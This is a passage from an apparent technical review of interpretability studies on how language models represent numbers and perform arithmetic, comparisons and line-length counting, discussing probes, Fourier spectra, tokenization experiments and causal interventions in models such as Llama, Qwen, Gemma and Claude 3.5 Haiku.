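| 10 | 0.03 | 31 |
| 11 | 5.03 | 36 |
| 17 | 35.03 | 66 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 |

With the small B, numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can separate the ten groups perfectly. With the large B, every group stretches along almost the whole line, and the number 7 lies between the numbers 10 and 11. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches, so its accuracy is little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Yet Φ₁₀ is the same in both cases, because it depends only on A.

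The theorem needs two qualifications. The first part holds for probes fitted by logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used, but not for every linear classifier. Suppose four even numbers lie at −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers at 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average 0, but a cut at 0 still sorts six of the eight correctly. (Sorting all of them correctly does require different averages.)

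The second part is about power at period 10, which can be high without a visible spike. With B = 10A, for example, the formula reduces to e(n) = A × n, an evenly spaced number line, which has plenty of power at period 10 but no more than at neighbouring periods. The proof uses values of B above 9A, where the power at period 10 barely stands out, if at all. The example with A = 5 and B = 31 does have a spike, with about 2.6 times as much power at period 10 as at neighbouring periods.

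### The LSTM comparison

Fu and colleagues also found the gap between spikes and readable digits in trained networks. They trained several kinds of network, mostly with about 300 million parameters, on the same ten billion tokens of educational web text, using Llama 3's tokenizer. One was an LSTM, an older design that reads text token by token and has no attention. AdamW and Muon are procedures for updating a network's weights during training.

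| System | κ for the last digit, AdamW | κ for the last digit, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1% | 85.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent network) | 69.7% | 77.8% |
| Mamba-2 (a newer recurrent network) | 80.1% | 76.7% |
| LSTM | about 0% | – |

All of them have spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer. But Fu and colleagues also measured the ratio of the distance between group averages to the scatter within groups, along the direction where this ratio is largest, and the LSTM's was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts, which suggests it learned little about numbers beyond how common they are. When they gave the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, its κ rose to 39%. The word-embedding method word2vec, trained on the same text, reached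 29.3%.

A Fourier spectrum alone is therefore weak evidence that a model distinguishes last digits. Zhou and colleagues filtered waves out of a running model, and Kantamneni and Tegmark patched helices into one. Both measured the effect on the answer, so this objection doesn't apply to their experiments.

A low probe score can also understate what a model represents. In the Muon-trained transformer, probes reach a κ of 85.4% for the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit, but only 63.5% for the remainder after division by 5, which the last digit determines. Predicting the last digit and converting it to the remainder after division by 5 would give a κ of at least 83%. The direct probe probably does worse because it has to put digits such as 2 and 7, which are on opposite sides of the period-10 circle, into the same class.

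### What the model learns from the surrounding text

To find out which features of the text make last digits readable, Fu and colleagues repeatedly retrained the transformer with Muon, each time restricting or altering what it could learn from.

| Change to the training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0% |
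| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Numbers cannot interact at all | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0% |

The spikes remained after every change, including the random draws, so number frequencies are enough to produce them, but readable last digits require more than frequencies. When numbers cannot interact, the model can learn about them only from nearby words, and κ falls to 45.0%. When the words no longer match the numbers but the number sequences remain realistic, κ falls to 28.8%. Nearby words and interactions between numbers evidently both contribute, but their exact shares can't be determined from the table, partly because mismatched words add misleading information as well as removing useful information.

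The original model later learned to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers faster than the model trained on random draws. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that readable remainders help with arithmetic. But the random draws also removed everything else a model can learn from text about individual numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remainders.

In larger pretrained models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), probes read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In some of these models, probes can also read remainders for divisors that have little to do with decimal notation. For division by 3, κ is 34.3% in Llama-3.2-1B and 99.8% in Llama-3-8B. For division by 7, κ is at chance in both Llama models but 84.4% in DeepSeek-V3. A preference for round numbers can't explain the results for 3 and 7, and Fu and colleagues did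 not trace their source.

### Waves from distance

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a theory of how text can produce waves for months, years and similar sequences. They assume that the chance of finding two words near each other depends, apart from how common each word is, only on the distance between what they stand for:

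P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Word-embedding methods learn the strongest patterns in a table of how often words occur together. When the entry for two words depends only on the distance between the things they name, such as the number of months between January and April, those patterns are sines and cosines. The embeddings of a repeating sequence such as the months then form a closed loop, while those of an open sequence such as the years form a curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found close matches to these predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model.

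The representations of the months still formed a loop after every sentence containing two month names was removed from the text. The proposed explanation is that many other words also vary with the season, so the words around "January" and "February" are similar even if the two names never appear in the same sentence.

The theory also predicts how strong each wave is. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the squared amplitude of the nth wave is proportional to

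1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ sets how quickly it falls off. Slow waves dominate, and faster ones get steadily weaker. This could help explain why number vectors vary smoothly with size. It can't explain separate spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, for which numbers ten apart must have something extra in common.

### Training on sums alone

Periodic embeddings can also come from sources other than text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. In one version, the operands had up to nine digits and were split into tokens of up to three digits. In the other, every operand and sum was a number below 1,000, represented by a single token.

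With several tokens, the sums wrap around at 1,000. In 123,456 + 654,789, for example, the last tokens add up to 1,245, so the model has to write 245 and carry 1. Each output token follows the rule

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit this rule because 1,000 is a multiple of each period, so the waves continue smoothly where the sum wraps around. In the single-token version, no sum exceeds 999, so none wraps around, and the training data would look the same if numbers wrapped at 1,111 instead.

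The results fit this explanation. On long additions, κ for division by 2, 5 and 10 was nearly perfect with both AdamW and Muon. On single-token additions, it stayed near chance, and the waves that appeared varied from run to run. With AdamW, the model learned to solve unseen sums in one run but not in the other.

However, the single-token version contained only about 500,000 different problems, each repeated roughly 1,000 times in training, which favours memorizing. A further experiment used six-digit addition in both conditions and changed only the tokenizer. Three-digit tokens led to the expected waves and readable remainders, and six-digit tokens led to neither. This comparison is better but still imperfect, because six-digit tokens require up to a million different embeddings, so each appears far less often in training.

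The periods also depend on the number system. A model trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 the model learned none of the remainders tested. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of smaller numbers with no common factor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), whereas 16 is not. This doesn't fully explain the result, because even in base 16 a model can determine whether a sum is odd just from whether its operands are odd.

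### How alike the embeddings of different models are

If similar training text leads to similar embeddings, the same numbers should be close together in models from different developers. Štefánik and colleagues tested this by comparing the distances between number embeddings across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For every pair of models, the agreement was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random tokens, although some Phi models matched the others less well.

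They also ranked the waves in each model's number embeddings by strength, and the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which this held, which makes the perfect agreement less striking. The agreement in distances is better evidence, since the LSTM comparison also shows that embeddings with similar spectra can differ greatly in what a probe can read from them.

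Štefánik and colleagues describe number representations as broadly interchangeable, but they did not insert one model's vector for a number into another model. Two models can have identical distances between numbers and still use different directions, as Gemma 4 does for numbers in text and images. The evidence for interchangeability is stronger within a model. In six models, a probe they trained on all but one of the model's layers decoded numbers from the remaining layer with nearly 100% accuracy, unless that layer was the first or last.

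These probes also show how models keep track of numbers that span several tokens. In a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters, probes at the last token of a long number recovered the preceding token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and the probes could hardly recover the fifth token back.

### Correcting errors with periodic vectors

Štefánik and colleagues then asked whether a more regular periodic pattern would improve a model's answers. They trained probes based on sine waves to read the correct result of a multiplication or division at each layer. For every number y, they constructed a vector e_y that the probes read as y. When the model gave a wrong answer, they mixed the vector for the correct one into its activation h:

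h′ = αh + (1 − α)e_y

This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, with the best α for each case. Vectors built with Kadlčík and colleagues' earlier, less strictly periodic probe almost always did worse.

The experiment shows that the model can use a result encoded in this periodic form. It doesn't show that irregular waves caused the errors, because e_y supplies the correct answer along with the regular pattern. A control could use an equally regular vector for a wrong number. If the model then wrote that number, the effect would come from the vector's content rather than its regularity. Kadlčík and colleagues' adjustment of four input embeddings in Llama 3 1B is better evidence that regularity helps, because it reduced addition errors without supplying any answers.

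Štefánik and colleagues also tried removing layers whose output deviated from the pattern. This improved accuracy in four of six cases, and it too required no knowledge of the answer.

### Grouping digits from the left or the right

Tokenization already affected arithmetic in early chat models. GPT-3 had single tokens for only some three-digit numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had single tokens for all of them and split longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) compared this with grouping from the right, which they enforced by inserting commas. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on operands of seven to nine digits.

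| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First operand | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second operand | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
| GPT-3.5, accuracy on all problems | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4, accuracy on all problems | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Other separators such as # worked about as well as commas, so familiarity with commas does not explain the effect. Extra tokens, which might give the model more time to compute, did not help when the digits were still grouped from the left.

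Nearly all of GPT-3.5's difficulty came from sums with more digits than either operand, like the one in the table. With digits grouped from the left, it solved only 8.25% of them. In almost every failure, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries had no clear effect.

The example suggests why the fourth digit is hard. The first tokens of the operands, 830 and 352, add up to 1,182, or 1,183 with the carry. The first token of the answer is therefore 118, and the 3 goes into the next token, together with digits from the second pair. When the sum is no longer than the operands, the groups line up and this problem does not arise.

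When examples in the prompt showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the operands with commas before adding, it did nearly as well as when it received them with commas. Singh and Strouse also found a smaller gap in larger models. They studied only the answers, so their results don't show what changed inside the models. The commas changed the grouping of both the operands and the answer, so the results also don't show which mattered more.

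### Separating input from output

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that tokenization matters mainly through its effect on the output. A model that writes 578 as one token has to determine all three digits in a single step, and in training it receives one error signal for the whole number. A model that writes 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens can leave the later digits to later steps, and it receives an error signal for each digit.

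The paper's minimal computation hypothesis, derived from this, is that a model computes what its next output token requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more. A probe applied just before the answer should therefore find all three digits in a model that outputs the whole number as one token, but only the first digit in a model that outputs one digit at a time.

They trained small transformers with about 3.4 million parameters on three-digit addition, using every combination of digit tokens and whole-number tokens for input and output. In the main experiment they reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. This puts the units first, so each digit depends only on carries the model has already computed. They repeated the experiment with the digits in normal order. The table shows the average accuracy of the best trained models in each condition.

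| Input tokens | Output tokens | Accuracy, reversed order | Accuracy, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 89.9% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the output format and hardly on the input format. The accuracies in reversed order don't support this. Switching the output from digits to whole numbers lowers accuracy by 1.1 or 13.3 percentage points, depending on the input, and switching the input lowers it by 1.4 or 13.6. The course of training is better evidence for their conclusion, because models that output digits learned quickly and reliably whatever the input was, while models that output whole numbers learned less reliably. The results in normal order also fit the conclusion better, since both kinds of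 model that output digits reached 100% accuracy.

The probes in reversed order gave the predicted result. At the equals sign, they could read all three digits from the last layer of models that write each number as a single token, although the units digit was harder to read when the input numbers were also single tokens. In models that write one digit at a time, the probes could read only the units digit. The tokenization of the input made little difference.

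In the models with whole-number tokens on both sides, linear probes could read the digits, but probes that look for digits on a circle failed. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that single-token addition doesn't by itself lead to periodic embeddings. The circles in Llama 3, which also uses whole-number tokens, therefore probably come from its training text or from longer numbers.

### Why later digits become readable in normal order

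In normal order, the first digit can depend on a carry, so even a model that writes one digit at a time needs some information about later digits before it writes the first. The table shows how often linear probes correctly decode the later digits in these models. Chance accuracy is about 10%.

| Input tokens | Second digit, reversed | Second digit, normal | Third digit, reversed | Third digit, normal |
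|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Baeumel and colleagues attribute the increase to the need for carries. This may fully explain it in models that take digits as input. A carry from the tens column makes a small tens digit more likely, so a probe given only the carry could guess that digit correctly about 19% of the time. Carries can't explain the 69% and 56% in models that take whole numbers as input, which represent much more about the later digits than the first digit requires. In normal order, input tokenization therefore strongly affects what these models represent.

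If their argument applies to large models, comparisons of arithmetic ability often mix models trained on different tasks. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 recent conference papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned how the models tokenize numbers, and 83 compared models with different number tokenization without noting the difference. The evidence from large models is indirect. The digit groups that *Modular Arithmetic* found differ between models with whole-number tokens and Gemma 2 9B, but each of these models uses the same tokens for input and output, so the difference could come from either the input or the output tokens.

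### The stored digit in Gemma 4

Juan and colleagues found directions in Gemma 4's hidden states that encode the second digit before the model outputs the first, which seems to contradict the minimal computation hypothesis.

Digit order only partly explains this. Gemma 4 needs the carry from the units to write the tens digit, but the hidden directions have a similar geometry when it only repeats a number, which requires no carry.

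Scale is another difference, since Gemma 4 has thousands of times as many parameters as the small transformers. But size alone doesn't make a model store its whole answer, since Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B seem to store only about one digit ahead. Gemma 4 might do the same, because with results below 100 the stored digit is always the next one.

Later training may also matter, because it can reward complete answers and so might lead a model to prepare them early. Baeumel and colleagues limit their argument to ordinary next-token training, but Juan and colleagues studied a version of Gemma 4 that had been further trained to follow instructions. Nobody has compared the hidden directions before and after this further training.

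But ordinary training could produce them too. When a transformer predicts the second digit, its attention heads can read the vector from which it predicted the first. The error signal for the second digit passes back along the same path and can change what the model stores in that vector. Baeumel and colleagues consider only the error signal at that position. In Gemma 4, the stored digit reaches the next step through attention. A model can also work out the second digit again from the operands, as the small transformers apparently do when the digits are in reversed order.

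Testing three-digit answers would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose Gemma 4 is about to write the 5 of 578, and a researcher replaces the hidden directions with those for 572. If the model then writes 572, it had already stored the last digit, two places ahead. If it still writes 578, it probably prepares only the next digit and computes the last one later.

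## Comparing two quantities

To decide whether 17 or 35 is larger, a model needs only their order, not an exact result. Comparing numbers therefore tests whether models use the same encoding in different ways.

### A price between two bounds

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, ran one of the first subspace searches on a language model with billions of parameters. They studied Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained an instruction to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

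The researchers wrote down four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- Lower bound: store whether the price is above the lower bound, then check the upper bound when answering
- Both bounds: store one yes-or-no result for each bound, and say yes if the price passes both checks
- Midpoint: calculate the midpoint of the bounds, and check that the price is no further from it than half the width of the range
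- Bracket: store the two bounds together as one interval, and check the price against it

Suppose the base prompt has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, while the donor has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer to both is no, because the base price is below its lower bound and the donor price is above its upper bound. The donor price passes the lower-bound check, so if a swap transfers that result, the base passes both checks and Alpaca should say yes. If the swap copies the donor's answer instead, Alpaca should still say no.

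The search method, Boundless DAS, also learns how many directions to use for each variable. Wu and colleagues applied it at seven layers and at token positions from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the highest IIA found at any layer and position.

| Causal model | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Both bounds | 86% | 50% |
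| Midpoint | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket | 72% | 60% |

The yes-or-no variables clearly fit best, and each needed only 5–10% of the vector's 4,096 dimensions. Swaps worked well near the end of the price at layer 10 and at the last token in later layers, but less well at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca completes the checks near the price and later copies the results to the last token.

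The low scores for the other two causal models are less conclusive. The bounds come before the price in the prompt, so Alpaca could store a midpoint or an interval at those earlier tokens, where the researchers did not search.

The subspaces also worked on new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained one for the lower bound using prompts with a price range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars. When they tested it on a range of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars, the IIA stayed at about 95%. A price of 4 dollars is below the first lower bound but above the second, so the subspace can't just represent a fixed set of prices. Adding unrelated sentences, or asking for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no, only lowered the IIA for both bounds from 86% to 83%.

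Robustness checks matter because the search can also appear to succeed by accident. In a LLaMA network with random weights, it reached an IIA of up to 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The IIA fell to 0% in every robustness check.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used the same two boundary checks to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer price questions correctly. They copied the variables from a new prompt into prompts the model had already solved, and tested whether the answers changed as expected. When they changed the currency format, for example from dollars to lira, this method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for both the model's confidence and a probe at the last token.

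### Years and birthdays

Researchers first traced a comparison in a much smaller model, GPT-2 small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. Attention heads bring the start year to the last token, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then make later years more likely. The vectors entering those MLPs lie in order of year, but removing the directions that show this order hardly affected the model's performance.

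The same components also handle price ranges, but GPT-2 sometimes uses them where they give the wrong answer. Given a prompt saying that a war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still assigns more probability to numbers above 32. Hanna and colleagues therefore place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and a general ability to compare.

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B whether one person was born before another. The prompt contained no years, so the model had to recall them. The researchers looked for directions along which the model's activations vary with the recalled values, and five directions explained more than 80% of the variation in birth years, death years and latitudes.

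They then shifted the second person's or place's vector along the first of these directions. For birth and death years, these shifts changed far more answers than random shifts did, mainly in the first half of the layers. The difference was smaller for latitudes, but the model was barely better than chance at comparing them. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results for birth years.

El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer as an effect, which weakens the evidence. If the shift makes the second person appear to have been born later, the answer to "Was the first born before the second?" should change only from no to yes. Changes from yes to no would suggest that the shift had disrupted the comparison.

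### How one model finds the larger number

Hindupur and colleagues, who found that a single coordinate per number controls which one Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks as the larger, also traced how the model compares them. In "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", an attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the last token of the second. The relevant part of the vector there is then

x = f₁(y₁)·v₁ + f₂(y₂)·v₂

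where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, f₁ and f₂ turn each number into a position on a line, and v₁ and v₂ are directions nearly at right angles. The model needs two directions because adding both sizes along the same one could lose their order. For example, 60 and 10 would give the same total as 10 and 60. Before the head copies it, the first number's size lies along a direction more similar to v₂, so the copying also separates the two.

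Twelve MLP neurons, six in layer 14 and six in layer 15, contribute much of the comparison. The layer 14 neurons respond to particular ranges of the numbers, and some compare the two numbers only within such a range. The layer 15 neurons combine these partial results and respond positively whenever the second number is larger. When Hindupur and colleagues held all twelve neurons at their original activations, swapping the two sizes succeeded much less often. By contrast, the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition respond to the sum's position on a circle, as an exact answer requires.

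After layer 15, a single direction encodes whether the larger number comes first or second in the prompt, not its value. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations encoded that the first number was larger, so the model answered with the first number in the second prompt.

In the experiments, intervening on these directions was enough to change the model's answer when the numbers were not too close, but the model may also compare them in other ways.

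### Quantities with units

With units, the larger number may belong to the smaller quantity. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". For numbers r₁ and r₂ with units of size s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

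The first bracket is the number difference and the second is the unit difference. If the margin is positive, the first quantity is larger. With base-10 logarithms, the margin for 110 cm and 1.2 m is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Qwen3-4B-Base was right only 75–79% of the time when the quantities were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, but almost always right when they differed by a factor of ten or more.

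Sasaki and colleagues then fitted surrogate models, simple regressions that predict how strongly the language model prefers one answer over the other. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each regression explained for metric lengths.

| Information given to the regression | R², all pairs | R², within a factor of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
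| Both quantities converted to one scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

A linear regression on the margin must predict weak preferences for close pairs, and those predictions would be wrong if the model switched sharply at the boundary. Small neural networks can represent such a switch, but they gave a similar result. For close pairs, their R² was 0.356 with the exact margin, 0.359 with the converted quantities and 0.736 with the number and unit differences.

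The heuristic in the last row of the table can't always agree with conversion. When 110 cm or 130 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the quantity in centimeters has the larger number and the one in meters has the larger unit. The heuristic gives each of these facts a fixed weight, so it must rank the quantities the same way in both comparisons. But 1.2 m is 120 cm, which is longer than 110 cm and shorter than 130 cm. If the number has more weight, the heuristic wrongly ranks 110 cm above 1.2 m. If the unit has more weight, it wrongly ranks 1.2 m above 130 cm.

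Qwen3-4B-Base seems to use more than this heuristic. When two close quantities have different units, the two facts usually imply opposite answers, so the heuristic would be right about half the time. Even if it were always right when the units match, it would reach 77% overall only if more than half of the close pairs shared a unit, which is unlikely with at least four units to choose from.

### Swapping differences and converted values

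Sasaki and colleagues also used DAS to look for the number and unit differences inside the model. Their swaps take the number difference from one donor and the unit difference from another. Suppose the base prompt compares 6 m with 4 m, the first donor compares 500 cm with 1 m, and the second donor compares 8,000 mm with 2 m. The first quantity is larger in all three prompts. The first donor supplies a number ratio of 500 to 1, and the second supplies a unit ratio of 1 to 1,000. Combining these ratios makes the first quantity half as large as the second, so the model should answer 4 m after the swap.

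The table compares this with swaps of other variables in Qwen3-4B-Base at the last token of the second quantity. The scores are averages over layers 18, 20 and 22, and chance is 50%. The test matched the base prompts and expected answers across conditions.

| Variables swapped | IIA |
|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| Converted value of each quantity | 80.8% |
| Number difference and the size of each unit | 80.5% |
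| Each number and each unit size separately | 77.7% |

The two differences also did best in the other models and with other units, including mixtures of metric and imperial ones. When Sasaki and colleagues assigned the donors to the wrong subspaces or used random directions, the IIA fell to about chance.

These scores suggest that the model compares the numbers and the units separately, then combines the results. They don't show that it uses a heuristic, because the exact number and unit differences add up to the exact margin. A model that combined them precisely would always be right without converting either quantity. Sasaki and colleagues used this exact sum to determine the expected answer after each swap. The evidence for a heuristic therefore comes from the regressions, where only the rough versions of the differences explain the model's preferences when the two quantities are close.

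A more specific swap could test the heuristic directly. In the example above, the number ratio could come from 2,000 cm and 1 m instead of 500 cm and 1 m. The first quantity would then be twice as large as the second, so the answer should change from 4 m to 6 m. But the first quantity would still have the larger number and the smaller unit, so a model that used only these two facts would still answer 4 m.

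### Is there a single value for size?

When Qwen2.5 compares plain numbers, changing a single coordinate per number is enough to change the result, though the coordinate's direction depends on where in the prompt the model stores it. These experiments don't show whether addition uses the same coordinate. To test this, researchers could give the model 17 + 35 and change the coordinate for 17 to its value for 40, leaving the circles unchanged. If addition takes the rough size from this coordinate and the last digit from the circles, the model should treat 17 as 37, the nearest number to 40 that ends in 7, and answer 72.

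To affect a comparison, a coordinate that represents size also has to be available when the model makes the comparison. Cacioli's patches affected Llama's comparisons at an early layer but hardly affected them at a late one. Cacioli suggests that late layers keep magnitude for other purposes, such as predicting the text that follows.

The case for a single value is weaker when the same size can be written in different ways. Models often fail to compare numbers in different notations even when a linear probe can recover the size of both. A single value for length would have to be the same for 110 cm and 1.1 m. Swapping the converted values worked well above chance, so Qwen3-4B-Base may represent them to some extent, but the separate differences controlled its answers better. This comparison covered only the end of the second quantity, so the model could still have stored a converted value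 for the first quantity at an earlier token.

Models that write out their working often convert units. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking began by converting 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm. It also converted units when comparing 53.358 cm with 0.047 mm, but then just noted that the second length was a tiny fraction of a millimetre.

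## Character counts and the end of a line

Source code, old emails and scanned court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, a model has to predict where each line breaks, which depends on how many characters the line already has. Unlike the 17 in 17 + 35, neither this count nor the maximum width is written in the prompt. The model receives the text as tokens, which average about 4.5 characters but vary in length, so the number of tokens doesn't determine the number of characters.

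*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. Its main example is a text wrapped at 50 characters. The last line ends with "also called" and is 42 characters long so far. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it and the full stop after it, the line would reach 52 characters. Haiku predicts a line break instead, with a probability of 0.79. In a matching prompt where the next word is "tin", which fits, Haiku writes the word.

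The decision depends on the character count (42), the line width (50) and the length of the next word. The first two give the number of characters remaining (8). Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching but made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They found better candidate features with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that needs no labels. They then measured these features on ordinary prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapts to each width by the third line.

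### Adding up token lengths

In principle, one attention head could count the characters in a line. Suppose it gives each token since the last line break the same small attention weight α, and gives the rest of its attention to the line break. If the line break contributes nothing, and each token contributes a fixed vector v multiplied by its length ℓ, then after j tokens the head's output is

α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ)·v

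This is proportional to the number of characters. The method works for up to 1/α tokens, at which point no attention is left for the line break.

Haiku's heads are cruder, and each covers a different part of the line. Gurnee and colleagues describe one first-layer head in detail. For about the first four tokens, it attends only to the line break, and its output points toward character counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. Further along, it spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, the line must contain about eight tokens, so the head's default estimate is 40 characters. It shifts this estimate down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long.

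Other heads do the same at different distances from the line break. The summed output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads also use the first layer's estimate and make it more precise. MLPs matter less here than they do when models add numbers. Attention affects the representation of the count about four times as much as MLPs do.

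### Forty-two as a point on a curve

Ten crosscoder features respond to the character count, each over its own range. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, for example, the features covering roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters are both active. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strength indicates where the count lies between them. The ranges widen as the count grows, much as the representations of written numbers are closer together for larger numbers.

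To see the shape behind these features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The curve resembles a helix in the first three of these dimensions, and the vectors for written numbers also resemble a helix.

A probe alone could not have revealed the curve. A linear probe for the count reaches an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, which corresponds to errors of roughly four or five characters. A set of 150 classifiers, one for each count, has a root mean squared error of 5, so assuming a straight line loses hardly any accuracy. In their work on words for years, Karkada and colleagues explain how a linear probe can read a quantity that lies on a strongly curved path. The probe can recover the year from coordinates that each rise and fall like a wave, and each faster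 wave it can use makes the estimate more precise.

The causal evidence comes from two experiments. In one, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions of the curve at a single early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. In the other, they replaced the count at the end of the aluminum prompt with a different count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

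Here h is the vector in the ordinary run, and μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average vectors for counts of 42 and c. The researchers made this change at three neighbouring early layers, for both "called" and "also", keeping the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called". Since "aluminum." needs ten characters and the width is 50, a model that uses the substituted count should continue the line if c is at most 40 and break it if c is higher. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter the model's decision. This intervention is as direct as swapping an operand in an addition, but it was tested on only one prompt.

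The formula moves the vector from one point on the curve to another, rather than pushing it along a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared the two methods on a model that predicts numbers from a distribution whose mean lies between 300 and 700. Steering along the curve kept the predictions close to the intended distribution, while straight-line steering moved them far from any distribution of that kind.

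### Matching the count with the width

Haiku represents the line width at the line-break tokens, where it has counted the characters since the previous break. The widths lie on a separate curve from the current character count, and the model has to compare a point on each curve to compute how much room is left.

The model compares the character count of the current line with the line width using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly similar, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. A boundary head turns the counts into queries and the widths into keys, and how well they match determines where it attends. After this step, the cosine reaches almost 1 and each count best matches a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the line break when the line is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues found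 almost no such structure in a randomly chosen head of the same layer.

A simplified version with one circle shows how the offset arises. Let a count of i be at angle ωi and a width of k at angle ωk, where ω is the angle per character. If the head rotates the counts forward by ωε, the match between them is

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The match between the character count and the line width is strongest when exactly ε characters remain on the line. With ε = 8, a count of 42 matches a width of 50 as well as a count of 92 matches a width of 100, so the same head works at any width.

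Three boundary heads in one layer together represent the number of characters remaining in the line. One head would not be enough, because its response rises and falls. The first head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Its output varies most from 0 to 10 and from 15 to 20 remaining characters, the second head's from 10 to 20, and the third's from 5 to 15. Each head's outputs lie almost on a straight line, but their sum forms a curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variation.

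Gurnee and colleagues repeated both causal tests on these two dimensions. As before, removing them mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks. Substituting a different number of remaining characters changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

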